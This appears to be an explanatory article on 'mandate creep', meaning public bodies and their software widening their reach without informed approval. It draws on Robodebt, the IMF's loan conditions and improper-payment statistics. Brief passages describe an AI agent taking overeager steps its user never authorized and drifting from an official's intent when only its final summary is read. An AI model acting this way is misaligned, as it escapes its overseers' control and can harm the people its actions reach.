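# Mandate creep in AI systems given broad administrative goals

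## What does mandate creep mean?

Mandate creep occurs when a public body or its software expands what it does, or whom it acts on, beyond what the people entitled to decide have knowingly approved. The idea applies especially to systems that pursue a broad administrative goal, such as "reduce improper benefit payments". Many quite different programmes would satisfy that goal, even though it sounds like one task.

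*Title 31* of the U.S. Code, which covers public money, defines an improper payment as any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. Federal agencies estimated that they made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, according to *Improper Payments* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Overpayments made up $153.1 billion of this and underpayments $10.0 billion. Another $14.3 billion had too little paperwork for anyone to tell whether the payments were proper. The remaining $8.4 billion was "technically improper", which generally means that the agency paid the right person the right amount but skipped a required step.

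An agency could therefore obey the instruction by recovering money from people it had overpaid, or by topping up the people it had underpaid. It could chase missing documents, or train its staff to keep better ones. It could demand more proof before paying anyone, which would lead some people with valid claims to give up. It could even pay nobody. GAO records a 100 per cent fall in estimated improper payments at the Restaurant Revitalization Fund, a pandemic aid scheme, in a year when the fund spent nothing. Someone who saw only the total of improper payments could not tell this from a real improvement. A rise in the total does not always mean that payments got worse, either. The 2025 total was $24 billion higher than the year before, largely because some programmes reported estimates that they had not reported in 2024.

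An instruction like this is a *broad optimization goal*, which tells someone to raise or lower a quantity without saying which means they may use. Governments can add conditions to such a goal. A presidential order of 2009, printed in the same title of the U.S. Code, told agencies to cut improper payments while protecting access for the people each programme was meant to serve. Each agency also had to explain to its inspector general how its plans would avoid unduly burdening those people. These conditions rule out cutting improper payments by paying nobody, but they don't specify whose bank records an agency may read or what penalty a claimant may face for a late form.

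### Mandate and scope

A *mandate* is the task and authority that an agency or system receives from someone entitled to grant them. Its *formal scope* is the people, data, decisions and powers that the mandate covers on paper. Its *effective scope* is the people, data, decisions and powers that the system reaches in practice. Mandate creep is growth of the effective scope without a properly informed decision by those entitled to widen it. Suppose the rules let a benefit office compare a claimant's declared earnings with tax records when a caseworker has a reason for doubt. If software now runs that comparison on every claimant every night, the effective scope has grown even though the rules have not changed.

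Mandate creep can occur even when a goal is so vague that almost anything an agency does could serve it, as with reducing improper payments, because the goal is only one part of the formal scope. Benefits law determines who owes what, data protection law restricts which records an agency may combine, and a budget decision approves one programme rather than every programme that might meet the same target. When the goal is vaguer, more depends on these other limits, and staff can more easily mistake the goal for permission.

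Two kinds of software can carry such a mandate. An *automated decision system* is software that makes or largely determines administrative decisions about people. It can be as simple as a rule that compares two figures. An *AI agent* is a model that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools. It might query a database, write a short program, read the output and send an email, without anyone specifying that sequence in advance. The categories overlap, since an agent that decided benefit claims would also be an automated decision system. But the scope of a fixed rule generally expands only when a person rewrites it, gives it new data or removes a check on it. An agent can expand its own scope during a task by taking a step that its user never authorized. Such a step is an overeager action if the agent takes it in pursuit of the user's own harmless task.

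### Four ways in which scope grows

Effective scope can grow in four ways, each shown here with an invented example:

- More people: a check designed for self-employed claimants comes to cover everyone on the benefit.
- More data: an office that used to compare payslips adds electricity bills, to see who really lives at an address.
- Heavier consequences: a mismatch that once led to a phone call now stops the payment.
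- Less human judgment per case: a caseworker who used to read each file now approves two hundred flagged cases with one click.

Growth in one often makes growth in another easier. Data is the clearest example. Fahey and Fernandez (2026) describe the power that government derives from data as "liquid, accumulable, and easily transferred among governmental officials". Once an agency holds the electricity bills, checking another group of claimants against them takes little extra work. With many more claimants to check, having a person read every file becomes expensive.

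### Why gradual change escapes debate

The nearest established concept is function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" to the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind, so a faster computer or a longer list of names does not necessarily qualify. "Imperceptibly" means that the people involved do not see it as a change of kind. The change is therefore contestable, because people have not debated a change that called for debate.

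According to Koops, the argument is missing because the change looks linear when it is not. A system that matches tax records against benefit claims might at first prompt a caseworker to phone the claimant about a mismatch. Later it might send an automatic letter, and later still that letter might create a debt if the claimant doesn't reply within a month. Each step alters one setting and looks like a little more of the same, so people scrutinize it as they would any small extension. Yet the state has moved from asking the claimant a question to asserting a debt that the claimant has to disprove. For Koops, creep also differs from innovation in that people have not sufficiently acknowledged the change as a transformation that needs discussion. Calling a change "creep" identifies it as such a transformation and calls for that discussion.

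Eugene Volokh, writing about slippery slopes on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests a simpler possible cause. People learn from experience that small changes seldom matter, so they may ignore the move from 0 to A and then the move from A to B, though they would have noticed a jump from 0 to E. This explains less than Koops's account does. Inattention explains how small changes add up unnoticed, but not how a committee that watched every step closely could still fail to see that the system had become a different kind of thing.

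Swedish surveillance law shows how this can happen in a legislature. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) summarizes the history, which Markus Naarttijärvi traced through legislative papers from 1945 to 2013. In the 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organizations whom it wanted to deport but could not safely send home, usually no more than three people a year. Official committees in the late 1980s refused to extend the power. A 2007 act extended it anyway, to other people who might commit terrorism or certain other crimes against national security, and the government cited the deportation rules as proof that this was nothing new. A 2012 act gave police access to the past locations of phones, with no fixed level of suspicion and no court order. Legislators reused an old analysis of the privacy harm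 almost word for word, although mobile phone records reveal far more than landline records. Naarttijärvi distinguishes growth in depth, growth in width and the weakening of safeguards, and thinks that weakened safeguards attract the least public interest because they are technical. The human check in a benefits system could be neglected in the same way.

*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, by Arif Kornweitz, objects to describing the repurposing of algorithmic systems as "creep". Kornweitz argues that organizations build these systems so that they can repurpose them, as when a system for controlling entry to company grounds is later used to track attendance or detect face masks. On this view, repurposing is normal, and treating it as an exception favors whoever decided what the "proper" purpose was. Kornweitz is probably right that repurposing is common, which is a reason to expect creep.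 The objection weakens the idea of mandate creep less than it weakens Koops's definition, because particular people grant a mandate, usually in writing, and others can look up what they granted instead of reading a natural purpose into the machine. Kornweitz's question about whose norms count still applies when people grant a mandate.

### Mission creep, goal displacement and error

Function creep can occur without mandate creep. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes American prescription databases that began as tools for prescribers and now serve in many places as criminal-investigation databases. This change is function creep, but state laws explicitly authorized the police access, so it is mandate creep only if the legislators did not understand what they were allowing.

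Mission creep occurs when an organization's activities shift away from its original mandate, as when a benefits office starts running job training. Mandate creep can occur without any such shift, if the office still only checks payments but reaches more people with harsher results. An office can also undergo mission creep without mandate creep, since a parliament may knowingly give it the new training role.

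In goal displacement, a means becomes an end. For example, a recovery team is set up to keep a benefit affordable and fair, but after some years its managers care only about how much money it recovers. This can happen while the team handles the same cases under the same powers. Goal displacement often gives people a motive to widen the scope, but the motive and the widening need separate evidence.

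Mandate creep is harder to distinguish from plain error, because a mistake can also extend a system beyond its formal scope. For example, a programmer might mistype a date, causing the office to send debt letters to people who left the benefit years ago. Nobody intended to include those people, and correcting the date removes them. With creep, the software does what its operators intend, and they treat its wider reach as normal. An error becomes creep when managers learn of it and let it continue.

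### Telling creep from legitimate growth

Mandates sometimes grow for good reasons, and a system may legitimately reach more people than it did last year. Whether the growth is legitimate depends on who widened the scope, whether they had the power to, and whether they knew what they were approving. A legislature that reads an accurate account of a new data match and votes for it has expanded the mandate legitimately, even if the policy is bad. It is mandate creep if a contractor adds the match to improve the hit rate, even if it catches real fraud. A minister who approves something that only parliament may allow has acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal power. Sweden's legislature had the power to pass its surveillance acts, but it may not have fully understood what it was approving, because it worked from an outdated picture of what phone records reveal.

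Cases are harder when ministers approve an expansion based on a false description. This happened with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. A Cabinet committee approved it as a budget measure on 25 March 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official in the department that designed the scheme had intentionally misled another department by telling its officers that the revised plan would not use averaging. The official also deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal and added an assurance that the method of assessing income would not change. An earlier royal commission had found that the omissions were apt to mislead Cabinet.

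Cabinet ministers had the authority to fund a compliance programme but not to alter the Social Security Act, and in 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security legislation. Their approval would therefore have been insufficient even if they had known all the facts. They also lacked an important fact about how Robodebt used averaging. Staff had long used it as a last resort, after an officer had looked for better evidence, but Robodebt skipped that search when a person did not reply. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly believed that this made no difference in principle, which is very close to what Koops means by an imperceptible transformation.

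There are two reasons to hesitate before calling Robodebt mandate creep. First, the Commission concluded that other departments, above all the Department of Finance, must have understood the averaging, because the projected savings depended on it. But the authority to approve lay with the ministers, so what Finance officials understood counts only if it reached the ministers. Second, ministers never know everything about what they approve. This proposal was one of 51 in a single portfolio's budget submission, and committee members worked mainly from summaries. Requiring full knowledge would invalidate most budget decisions. A fairer standard is that those who approve a system should know whom it will reach, what data it will use, what it can do to people and how closely a human will look at each case. Ministers could not learn that last point from the committee's papers, so by this standard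 Robodebt was mandate creep despite its Cabinet approval.

This verdict does not depend on blame, since mandate creep is compatible with either a mistake or a conspiracy. The royal commission thought that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, should have asked why an earlier warning about the need for new legislation had disappeared. The Commission disagreed with the royal commission and held that he could rely on his department's advice. It also quotes Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment in the class action over the scheme. He found little to show that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy.

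Robodebt used simple software that spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the other well-known case, involved a risk score used to select applications for checking. Neither system was an AI agent of the kind in use in 2026. People chose the data and the penalties and removed the safeguards, so the two cases are evidence about how officials behave when they pursue a broad goal with a machine. The claim that an agent with the same goal would widen its own reach needs separate argument and evidence.

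## Why do the missions of public agencies expand?

Officials were expanding the missions of their agencies long before they had software. Social scientists have several rival explanations, which differ mainly over who drives the expansion: staff who want their organization to survive, managers who want larger budgets, officials whom the legislature cannot watch closely, or a powerful outsider. Most of this research is about mission creep, so it applies to mandate creep only where the people entitled to approve an agency's new work did not knowingly approve it.

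### Survival and goal displacement

The oldest explanation is that people who work in an organization come to value it for its own sake. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) traces the idea to Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party in the early twentieth century. Later sociologists found the same pattern in public service organizations, whose members cared more about the organization's survival than about its founders' intentions. Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American regional development agency, belongs to this tradition. These writers also noticed that powerful outside groups can draw an organization into serving them.

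If an agency's original task shrinks or ends, its staff still have jobs, skills and a building, so they have good reason to find new work for the agency. But goal displacement, in which an organization's means become its ends, does not always lead to growth. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy and personality, Robert Merton described officials who follow a rule for its own sake after it has stopped serving its purpose. Such officials are more likely to turn away an unusual case than to look for new ones.

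Expansion can also start with individual employees. Warren, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 current and retired special agents, who enforce criminal tax law at the Internal Revenue Service, the U.S. tax authority, for *A Qualitative Inquiry into Mission Creep at the Criminal Investigation Division*. They found that effort had moved away from the division's primary purpose, and they attribute this to agents' personal preferences, which management had failed to restrain. They consider this an unusual finding among studies of mission creep. Interviews are a good way to learn about motives, but 30 of them cannot establish how much of the division's time went to other work.

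### Budget-seeking and its critics

In 1971 the economist William Niskanen published the first formal model of bureaucracy. In the model, the head of a public agency cannot keep a profit, and so seeks things that tend to come with a large budget, such as power, reputation and patronage. The agency is usually the only supplier of its service, and it knows the true cost better than the legislature does.

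Suppose a legislature values *q* thousand fraud checks a year at 100*q* − 5*q*² thousand dollars, so that each extra thousand checks is worth less than the last. Each thousand checks costs $60,000. The legislature does best when the value of additional checks equals their cost, so 100 − 10*q* = 60 and *q* = 4. The checks are then worth $320,000 and cost $240,000. But an agency that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose the largest programme whose value still covers its cost, so 100*q* − 5*q*² = 60*q* and *q* = 8. This doubles the agency's output and budget, but the checks are now worth $480,000 and cost $480,000, leaving the public with no net benefit.

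The evidence that officials seek larger budgets for personal gain is weak. Makris (2003), in *Administrative Bureaus with Standard Operating Procedures*, cites studies that found officials' salaries and careers do not depend significantly on the size of their agency's budget. Other economists think managers care about slack, the difference between their budget and the least they could spend to do their work. Slack pays for extra staff, lighter workloads and redecorated offices. A manager who wants slack has no special reason to take on more work.

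The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often refuse new tasks even when money comes with them. He gives the example of the FBI, which under J. Edgar Hoover resisted taking on drug enforcement for years. Wilson argued that agency heads value autonomy, by which he meant having a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals or critics. A new task threatens that autonomy if it brings controversy or blurs the agency's sense of its job.

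Even if Niskanen was right about motives, his model mainly explains why an agency does too much of what it already does. In the example, the legislature gets twice as many checks as it should want, but they are still the same kind of check. A budget-seeking manager might also volunteer for new kinds of work, but would have to ask the legislature for money, and legislators would see at least a description of the work. Robodebt's designers did ask for money, and the case counts as mandate creep because of how they described the work.

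### Drift between the legislature and the agency

Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. (The agent here is a person or an agency, not an AI system.) Legislators delegate because they lack the time and expertise to run programmes themselves, so they rely on people who know more than they do and may want something different. Drift is the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent does.

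Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in papers from 1987 and 1989 why legislators may be unable to close this gap even after they notice it. Suppose two chambers pass a law that both understand to require checks on 100,000 claimants a year, though one chamber privately wanted 200,000. If the agency then checks 180,000, the other chamber will object, but it needs a new law to reverse the change, and the first chamber has no reason to vote for one. The agency can therefore depart a long way from the original agreement as long as one chamber prefers the result. McCubbins and colleagues thought that legislators could foresee this and write procedures into the law, such as deadlines and duties to consult, that make it harder for an agency to change course unnoticed. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, treat this work as the best illustration of the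 optimistic view that Congress can keep agencies close to its wishes.

How well this works depends on what the principal can see. Makris points out that superiors in tax and pension offices can easily check whether a claimant supplied the right documents or how many cases an employee processed in a day, but find it much harder to judge whether the office could do the job more cheaply or needs more computers. Makris also doubts that outsiders will raise the alarm about such agencies, because the benefits and costs of their work are spread thinly over many people. That is only partly true of benefit checks, since a wrongly raised debt can fall heavily on one person. But that person seldom has an organization to complain through, so the effect may be much the same.

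When nobody can verify whether an agency is meeting its goal, legislators use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A peacetime army, for example, is supposed to be strong enough to defend the country, but nobody can prove that it is before a war, so legislators count its divisions and tanks. The total of improper payments is also a proxy.

Drift explains mandate creep better than budget-seeking does, because it concerns what an agency does as well as how much. But it is a less specific explanation, because an agency can also drift towards doing less than the legislature wanted. The theory predicts growth only if officials want it.

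### Lending conditions at the IMF

The history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, makes it possible to compare these explanations within one organization. Its founding treaty of 1944, the Articles of Agreement, did not provide for conditions on loans. In the early years the United States, the largest contributor, blocked lending until the Fund adopted a policy of requiring guarantees from borrowers. By 1950 lending had stopped. Babb and Buira describe the Fund as a young organization that then found a niche, as it began to specialize in loans to developing countries with measurable targets for government deficits and credit. Member countries did not give these conditions a clear legal basis until 1969.

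Peru's agreements illustrate the growth. The first, in 1954, was two pages long and set no explicit performance criteria, the formal conditions a borrower must meet to keep receiving money. The 1963 agreement was six pages long and included fiscal and monetary targets. The 1993 agreement was thirteen pages long and also covered trade liberalization, privatization and the deregulation of labour law.

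The need to survive explains part of the IMF's expansion. In the early 1970s the system of fixed exchange rates that it had policed collapsed, and many developing countries could borrow from private banks instead. The IMF had so few borrowers that it softened some of its loan conditions. It then built a close relationship with the banks, helping them get repaid while they supplied money it didn't have. Babb and Buira found that the share of its agreements with six Latin American and Caribbean countries that made staying up to date with foreign payments a formal condition rose from under 20 per cent in 1972 to 1981 to nearly 80 per cent in 1982 to 1996.

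The largest change began in the 1980s, when the Fund started to require *structural* reforms, meaning changes to an economy's institutions, such as selling state-owned companies. A government could drop an earlier deficit target once its loan ended, but it could not easily take back a company it had sold. The average programme had 2 structural performance criteria in 1987, 6 in 1990, 12 in 1995 and 16 in 1997, before the number fell to 12 in 1999. Counts of all structural commitments, including less formal ones, were much higher during the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, peaking at 73 for Thailand, 94 for South Korea and 140 for Indonesia.

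The Fund justified these reforms by citing the purposes in Article I of its treaty. These include promoting "high levels of employment and real income", which the Fund's leaders argued gave it a mandate to promote growth. Almost all economic policy affects employment and income, so this argument could extend the mandate to almost any of it. Joseph Gold, for many years the Fund's chief lawyer, thought the argument confused a purpose with a power, and that neither logic nor law allowed the Fund to turn its purpose into "jurisdiction over economic growth". The treaty's wording supports him. Under it, the Fund should help trade to grow and "contribute thereby" to employment and income, which makes prosperity a hoped-for result of the Fund's work on trade and payments rather than a separate area of work. The Fund also left growth out of its programmes' performance criteria, so it did not hold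 them to the purpose it cited.

The Fund also published guidelines in 1979 that recommended keeping conditions to a minimum, but they placed little obligation on staff, who went on deciding how many conditions each case needed. Later growth in conditions came partly through tools that bypassed the formal criteria. *Prior actions*, which are steps a government must take before it receives a loan, averaged less than 0.5 per agreement in 1987–90 and more than 5 in 1997–2000. Staff also gained discretion over whether borrowers that missed some of their targets, as most did, could still be paid. New guidelines in 2002 again recommended restraint, but an agreement with Turkey the following year included 38 prior actions and 42 structural benchmarks, which are less formal steps towards reform.

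### Was it creep or push?

Babb and Buira consider three causes of the structural conditions. The Fund's resources had fallen from 14 per cent of world imports in 1970 to 6 per cent in 1990, so it may have used tougher conditions to ration its money. Economists had also come to believe that growth required stable prices, which made the Fund's usual austerity look like a growth policy. Finally, the Reagan administration wanted free-market reforms abroad, and in 1985 Treasury Secretary James Baker called on the Fund and the World Bank to help bring them about. Babb and Buira think pressure from the U.S. Treasury mattered most, so they prefer the term *mission push*, which means expansion driven by a powerful outside party rather than by the organization itself.

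Babb and Buira call their evidence circumstantial, since the staff's internal discussions were not public. They argue that the Fund kept promoting the free movement of capital after many economists had turned against it, which suggests pressure more than conviction. But old habits would also explain this, and Babb and Buira themselves see a leftover from earlier economic thinking in the Fund's advice. They also point out that conditions on money laundering and terrorist financing suited American foreign policy and lay far outside the staff's expertise. This is more persuasive, but the terrorism conditions came after the steep rise of 1987 to 1997 and cannot explain it. According to a footnote in their paper, the Fund's staff repeatedly proposed structural conditions during the 1980s to the Executive Board, the body of country representatives that approves loans, while developing countries'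 representatives resisted fiercely. The staff may have been passing on American pressure, or they may have wanted the conditions themselves. Buira also worked for the secretariat of the Group of 24, which represents developing countries, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

The Treasury probably did shape what kind of conditions the Fund added. Whether it caused most of the growth is less certain.

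American pressure can also work in the opposite direction. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "mission creep" had knocked the IMF and the World Bank off course (Botros, *Scott Bessent says the World Bank and IMF need a total overhaul*, 2025). He wanted to use American leverage to "push" them in a new direction (Axios, *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank*, 2025). By October 2026 he thought the IMF was "getting back to basics", but wanted it to do more on global imbalances, including the role of exchange rates. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) also records a request to cut lower-value work. The United States, which Babb and Buira blame for the expansion, now complains of it but still wants to choose which tasks grow.

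Mission push is not always mandate creep. The Executive Board had the authority to approve loans, and it approved the performance criteria in each one. If its members understood what they were voting for, this part of the growth was properly approved, unless the treaty ruled it out. Prior actions are a clearer case of mandate creep, because the Board did not approve them and they did not appear consistently in the documents that governments signed. A country could therefore have to pass laws or lay off public employees on terms that the Fund's governing body had never voted on.

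### Do vaguer mandates lead to wider action?

The IMF's vague purpose clause made its expansion easier to defend, but the clause alone cannot explain why the expansion began when it did. The clause had been in the treaty, unchanged, since 1944, about forty years before anyone used it to justify structural conditions.

Researchers have measured how vague agencies' goals are, though mostly to study performance. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, distinguish four kinds of ambiguity. A mission can be hard to understand, hard to turn into specific instructions, hard to evaluate, or unclear about which of several goals comes first. They compared these measures with a survey of federal employees about their agencies. Agencies whose goals were hard to turn into instructions or hard to evaluate did worse on all four performance indicators: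 managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work. Agencies with unclear priorities did worse on managerial effectiveness. These results don't show whether vague goals lead agencies to expand, since an agency could perform badly without changing what it does or whom it affects.

Politics may also cause the vagueness. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, found that among 115 U.S. federal agencies, those that received more attention from Congress, the president and the media tended to have less clear priorities and goals that were harder to evaluate. Politicians who take an interest in an agency might also give it more to do. In that case, vague goals and a growing mission would appear together even if neither caused the other.

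The best-known research on how much freedom laws give agencies is about the legislators who write them. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued that Congress delegates less when the other party holds the presidency. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, a chapter of their book on the subject, set out to explain how politicians design statutes. They measured discretion by a law's length, assuming that longer laws leave agencies less room. We can learn from such studies when legislators choose to give agencies discretion, but not how agencies use it.

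Yackee and Yackee came closer to a direct test. They collected 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave new rule-making power to the U.S. Department of the Interior, whose responsibilities run from national parks to mining, and looked for formal rules that cited each statute. When Congress wrote that the department "shall" make rules, 45 of 72 statutes (63 per cent) led to at least one. When Congress wrote only that it "may", 115 of 318 did (36 per cent). After controlling for other factors, such as deadlines and the importance of the statute, they found that the odds of a rule were still roughly two to three times as high with "shall" as with "may". The length of the statute made no significant difference.

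This is evidence against the simple idea that officials seize whatever power they can get, since they left most of their permissions unused. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of vagueness, because a law can order an agency to make rules and still be vague about what they should achieve. Yackee and Yackee recorded whether a rule appeared, but not how far it reached or whether Congress would have liked it. They also left out informal guidance, which an agency might prefer if it wanted to extend its reach quietly. And an agency that ignores most of its permissions could still use the remaining few to expand its mission considerably.

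Agencies do not always write vague rules, even when vagueness could give them more discretion. Under a doctrine called *Auer* deference, American courts generally accepted an agency's interpretation of its own unclear rules. Critics feared that agencies would write vague rules and decide later what they meant. *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, tested this concern using the texts of federal rules from 1982 to 2016. It found that the rules did not become measurably vaguer as the doctrine grew more prominent, and that by one measure they arguably became more specific.

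So the link between vague mandates and wider action remains plausible but largely untested. The IMF case supports the narrower claim that a vague purpose helps people who already want to expand an agency's work justify doing so, and leaves those who object with fewer grounds to cite.

### What carries over to software

Explanations based on survival, budgets or personal preference don't apply to a program that matches tax records, because it has no salary, no career and no fear that someone will close its department. They still apply to the people around it. A manager may want a larger operation to run, and a contractor may earn more if the program covers more claimants.

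Some human reasons for not expanding also don't apply to software. The agency heads Wilson described turned down work that would bring them trouble. Limited time also held back the Interior Department. In the fullest of Yackee and Yackee's models, a statute was less likely to lead to a rule if Congress passed it in a year when the department was already proposing many others. Software removes much of that limit if checking a million claimants costs almost as little as checking a thousand. Replacing staff with software could therefore reduce both the pressure to expand and the resistance to it, and these theories do not show which effect is larger.

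Drift can occur without ambition or self-interest whenever the person who delegates a task cannot see everything that is done and the instructions omit something important. Both conditions can hold when an official gives an AI agent a goal such as "reduce improper payments" and reads only its final summary. The agent can then depart from what the official intended solely because the goal is incomplete, a possibility that optimization theory treats more precisely.

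Mission push carries over to AI systems most directly, because software makes it easier. The IMF's staff had to propose structural conditions to the Board repeatedly during the 1980s before the opposition gave way. By contrast, a minister's office that wants a fraud-detection program to cover another group of claimants may only need someone to change a setting.

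## How did Robodebt grow from a data check into mass debt raising?

Robodebt began as an extension of a routine check. From 2004 the Australian Department of Human Services, which administered benefits through its Centrelink program, compared the earnings benefit recipients declared with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. The check found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) by Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

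A discrepancy did not prove a debt, because an employer reported one total for a period of up to a year, while a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Staff therefore ranked the discrepancies by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the most serious each year. According to an overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), an officer read the file and asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The officer might raise a debt only after these steps.

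The department could afford to investigate only 20,000 discrepancies because checking each case by hand was expensive, so it left the other 280,000 or so alone. From 2010–11, however, it could store its matched data, and it built up a backlog that anyone with a cheaper method could return to.

### The savings proposal of 2015

The Coalition government elected in 2013 ranked budget control and debt reduction second among its priorities. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, told an interviewer he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". A senior official's notes of a meeting with Morrison the next day include the phrases "Welfare cop" and "Integrity package by Budget". Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) quoted the royal commission's account of these events in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, along with its finding that a sense of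 pressure had spread down the management hierarchy.

Officials at Human Services proposed working through the whole backlog, starting with 866,857 discrepancies from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. They expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per discrepancy. The proposal accounted for most of the A$1.7 billion the government hoped to save over five years through its Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments package.

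The department had the staff to investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. At that rate, the first three years of discrepancies alone would have taken about 29 years to investigate. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*, which covers the 2026 anti-corruption inquiry, reports that the official in charge knew this. The inquiry concluded that manual investigation, with averaging only as a last resort, would have made the scheme "physically and economically untenable".

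The savings therefore depended on raising debts without investigating them first. The royal commission identified five changes from the old process. Officials would treat the tax office's figure as the main evidence of earnings, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients would have to disprove it. If they did not, the department would automatically spread the total evenly across the period the employer had reported. The process would run online with as little staff involvement as possible, and the department would pursue several past years at once.

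Together these changes extended the checks to far more people, replaced enquiries with presumed debts and removed most of the human judgment. The data hardly changed at first, but officials now treated the same tax records as evidence of a debt rather than a reason to ask questions.

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had already advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A policy adviser added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. Human Services sent its proposal to Morrison on 12 February 2015, noting that the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February, which allowed officials to develop the idea and work on the necessary changes to policy and legislation.

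By 3 March the draft for Cabinet did not mention legal risk and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved this version, which also did not mention averaging, on 25 March. The royal commission found it not credible that anyone closely involved believed the scheme had really changed, since the number of reviews was the same and the expected savings were nearly the same. According to the commission, a lawful version would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits for years. Nobody asked Parliament to make this change, which would certainly have met opposition there.

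### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of a financial year. She receives a benefit for those 13 fortnights and correctly declares no earnings. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 over the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports the A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period of employment, because the rules do not require anything more precise.

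Averaging divides her A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, then on the averaged figures the department overpaid her by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 in each fortnight on benefit.

| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
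| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$450 | None, because she received no benefit |

The apparent debt is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a recovery fee, would raise it to A$6,435.

The department's first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. The woman did earn A$26,000 from that employer, so she might well have confirmed it. But unless she also entered her pay for each fortnight, the system would still average the total. The royal commission found that people who confirmed their earnings this way had no warning of what would follow.

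Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount in every fortnight of the reported period, but many people on benefits do not. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who prepared a report on the practice for the royal commission, explains that the assumption of stable earnings is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. It could also work in a recipient's favour, as Glenn pointed out, by spreading pay from fortnights on benefit into fortnights off it, but that does not make the method fair to someone who receives a false debt.

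### Who had to prove the debt

When a recipient did not reply under the old process, the officer still had to obtain evidence from the employer, whereas under Robodebt, Human Services raised a debt. The department had always asked recipients for payslips, but it now stopped using its legal powers to get the information from employers when recipients could not supply it. Glenn put this change first among the scheme's main efficiencies. The department saved money partly by shifting investigative work to recipients, who had no power to compel an employer to answer.

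Many people could not produce the records that officials wanted. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but officials were now asking about periods up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Former recipients had often moved house or stopped checking the online account to which the department sent its letters. After receiving advice on "behavioural insights", staff had also left the compliance team's telephone number out of those letters so that people would have to respond online.

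The demands had a weak legal basis even apart from the averaging. Staff wrote "You need to tell us", as if a reply were compulsory, but did not issue the formal notices that could have made it so. The penalty required evidence that someone had failed to report a change in income, but officials inferred this failure from the debt that averaging had produced.

If someone did not pay, the department could deduct money from their current benefit, take their tax refund or send a debt collector. Under the old process, an officer would have checked the case first.

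### From pilots to 20,000 letters a week

The department tested the method in 2015. According to Glenn, a two-stage pilot came before the government's approval, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the scheme as starting with a pilot later that year. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots got in touch with the department. Officials could therefore have expected most people to end up with averaged debts, because they would either not receive the letters or not understand what to do. The royal commission found that nobody had properly evaluated the trials before the department launched the full system.

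Mass use began on 1 July 2015 without the online system. At first, staff investigated 100,000 discrepancies by hand, using the approach that the software would later automate. So Human Services changed its standard of evidence a year before it automated the work. It relied on the Cabinet committee's approval for this, although nobody had told the committee about the new standard.

In its mid-year budget statement of December 2015, the government extended the scheme to the financial years 2013–14 and 2014–15. In the next year's statement it added 2015–16, 2016–17 and 2017–18, two of which had not yet ended. Each extension brought in more people and more data, and continued the unlawful averaging.

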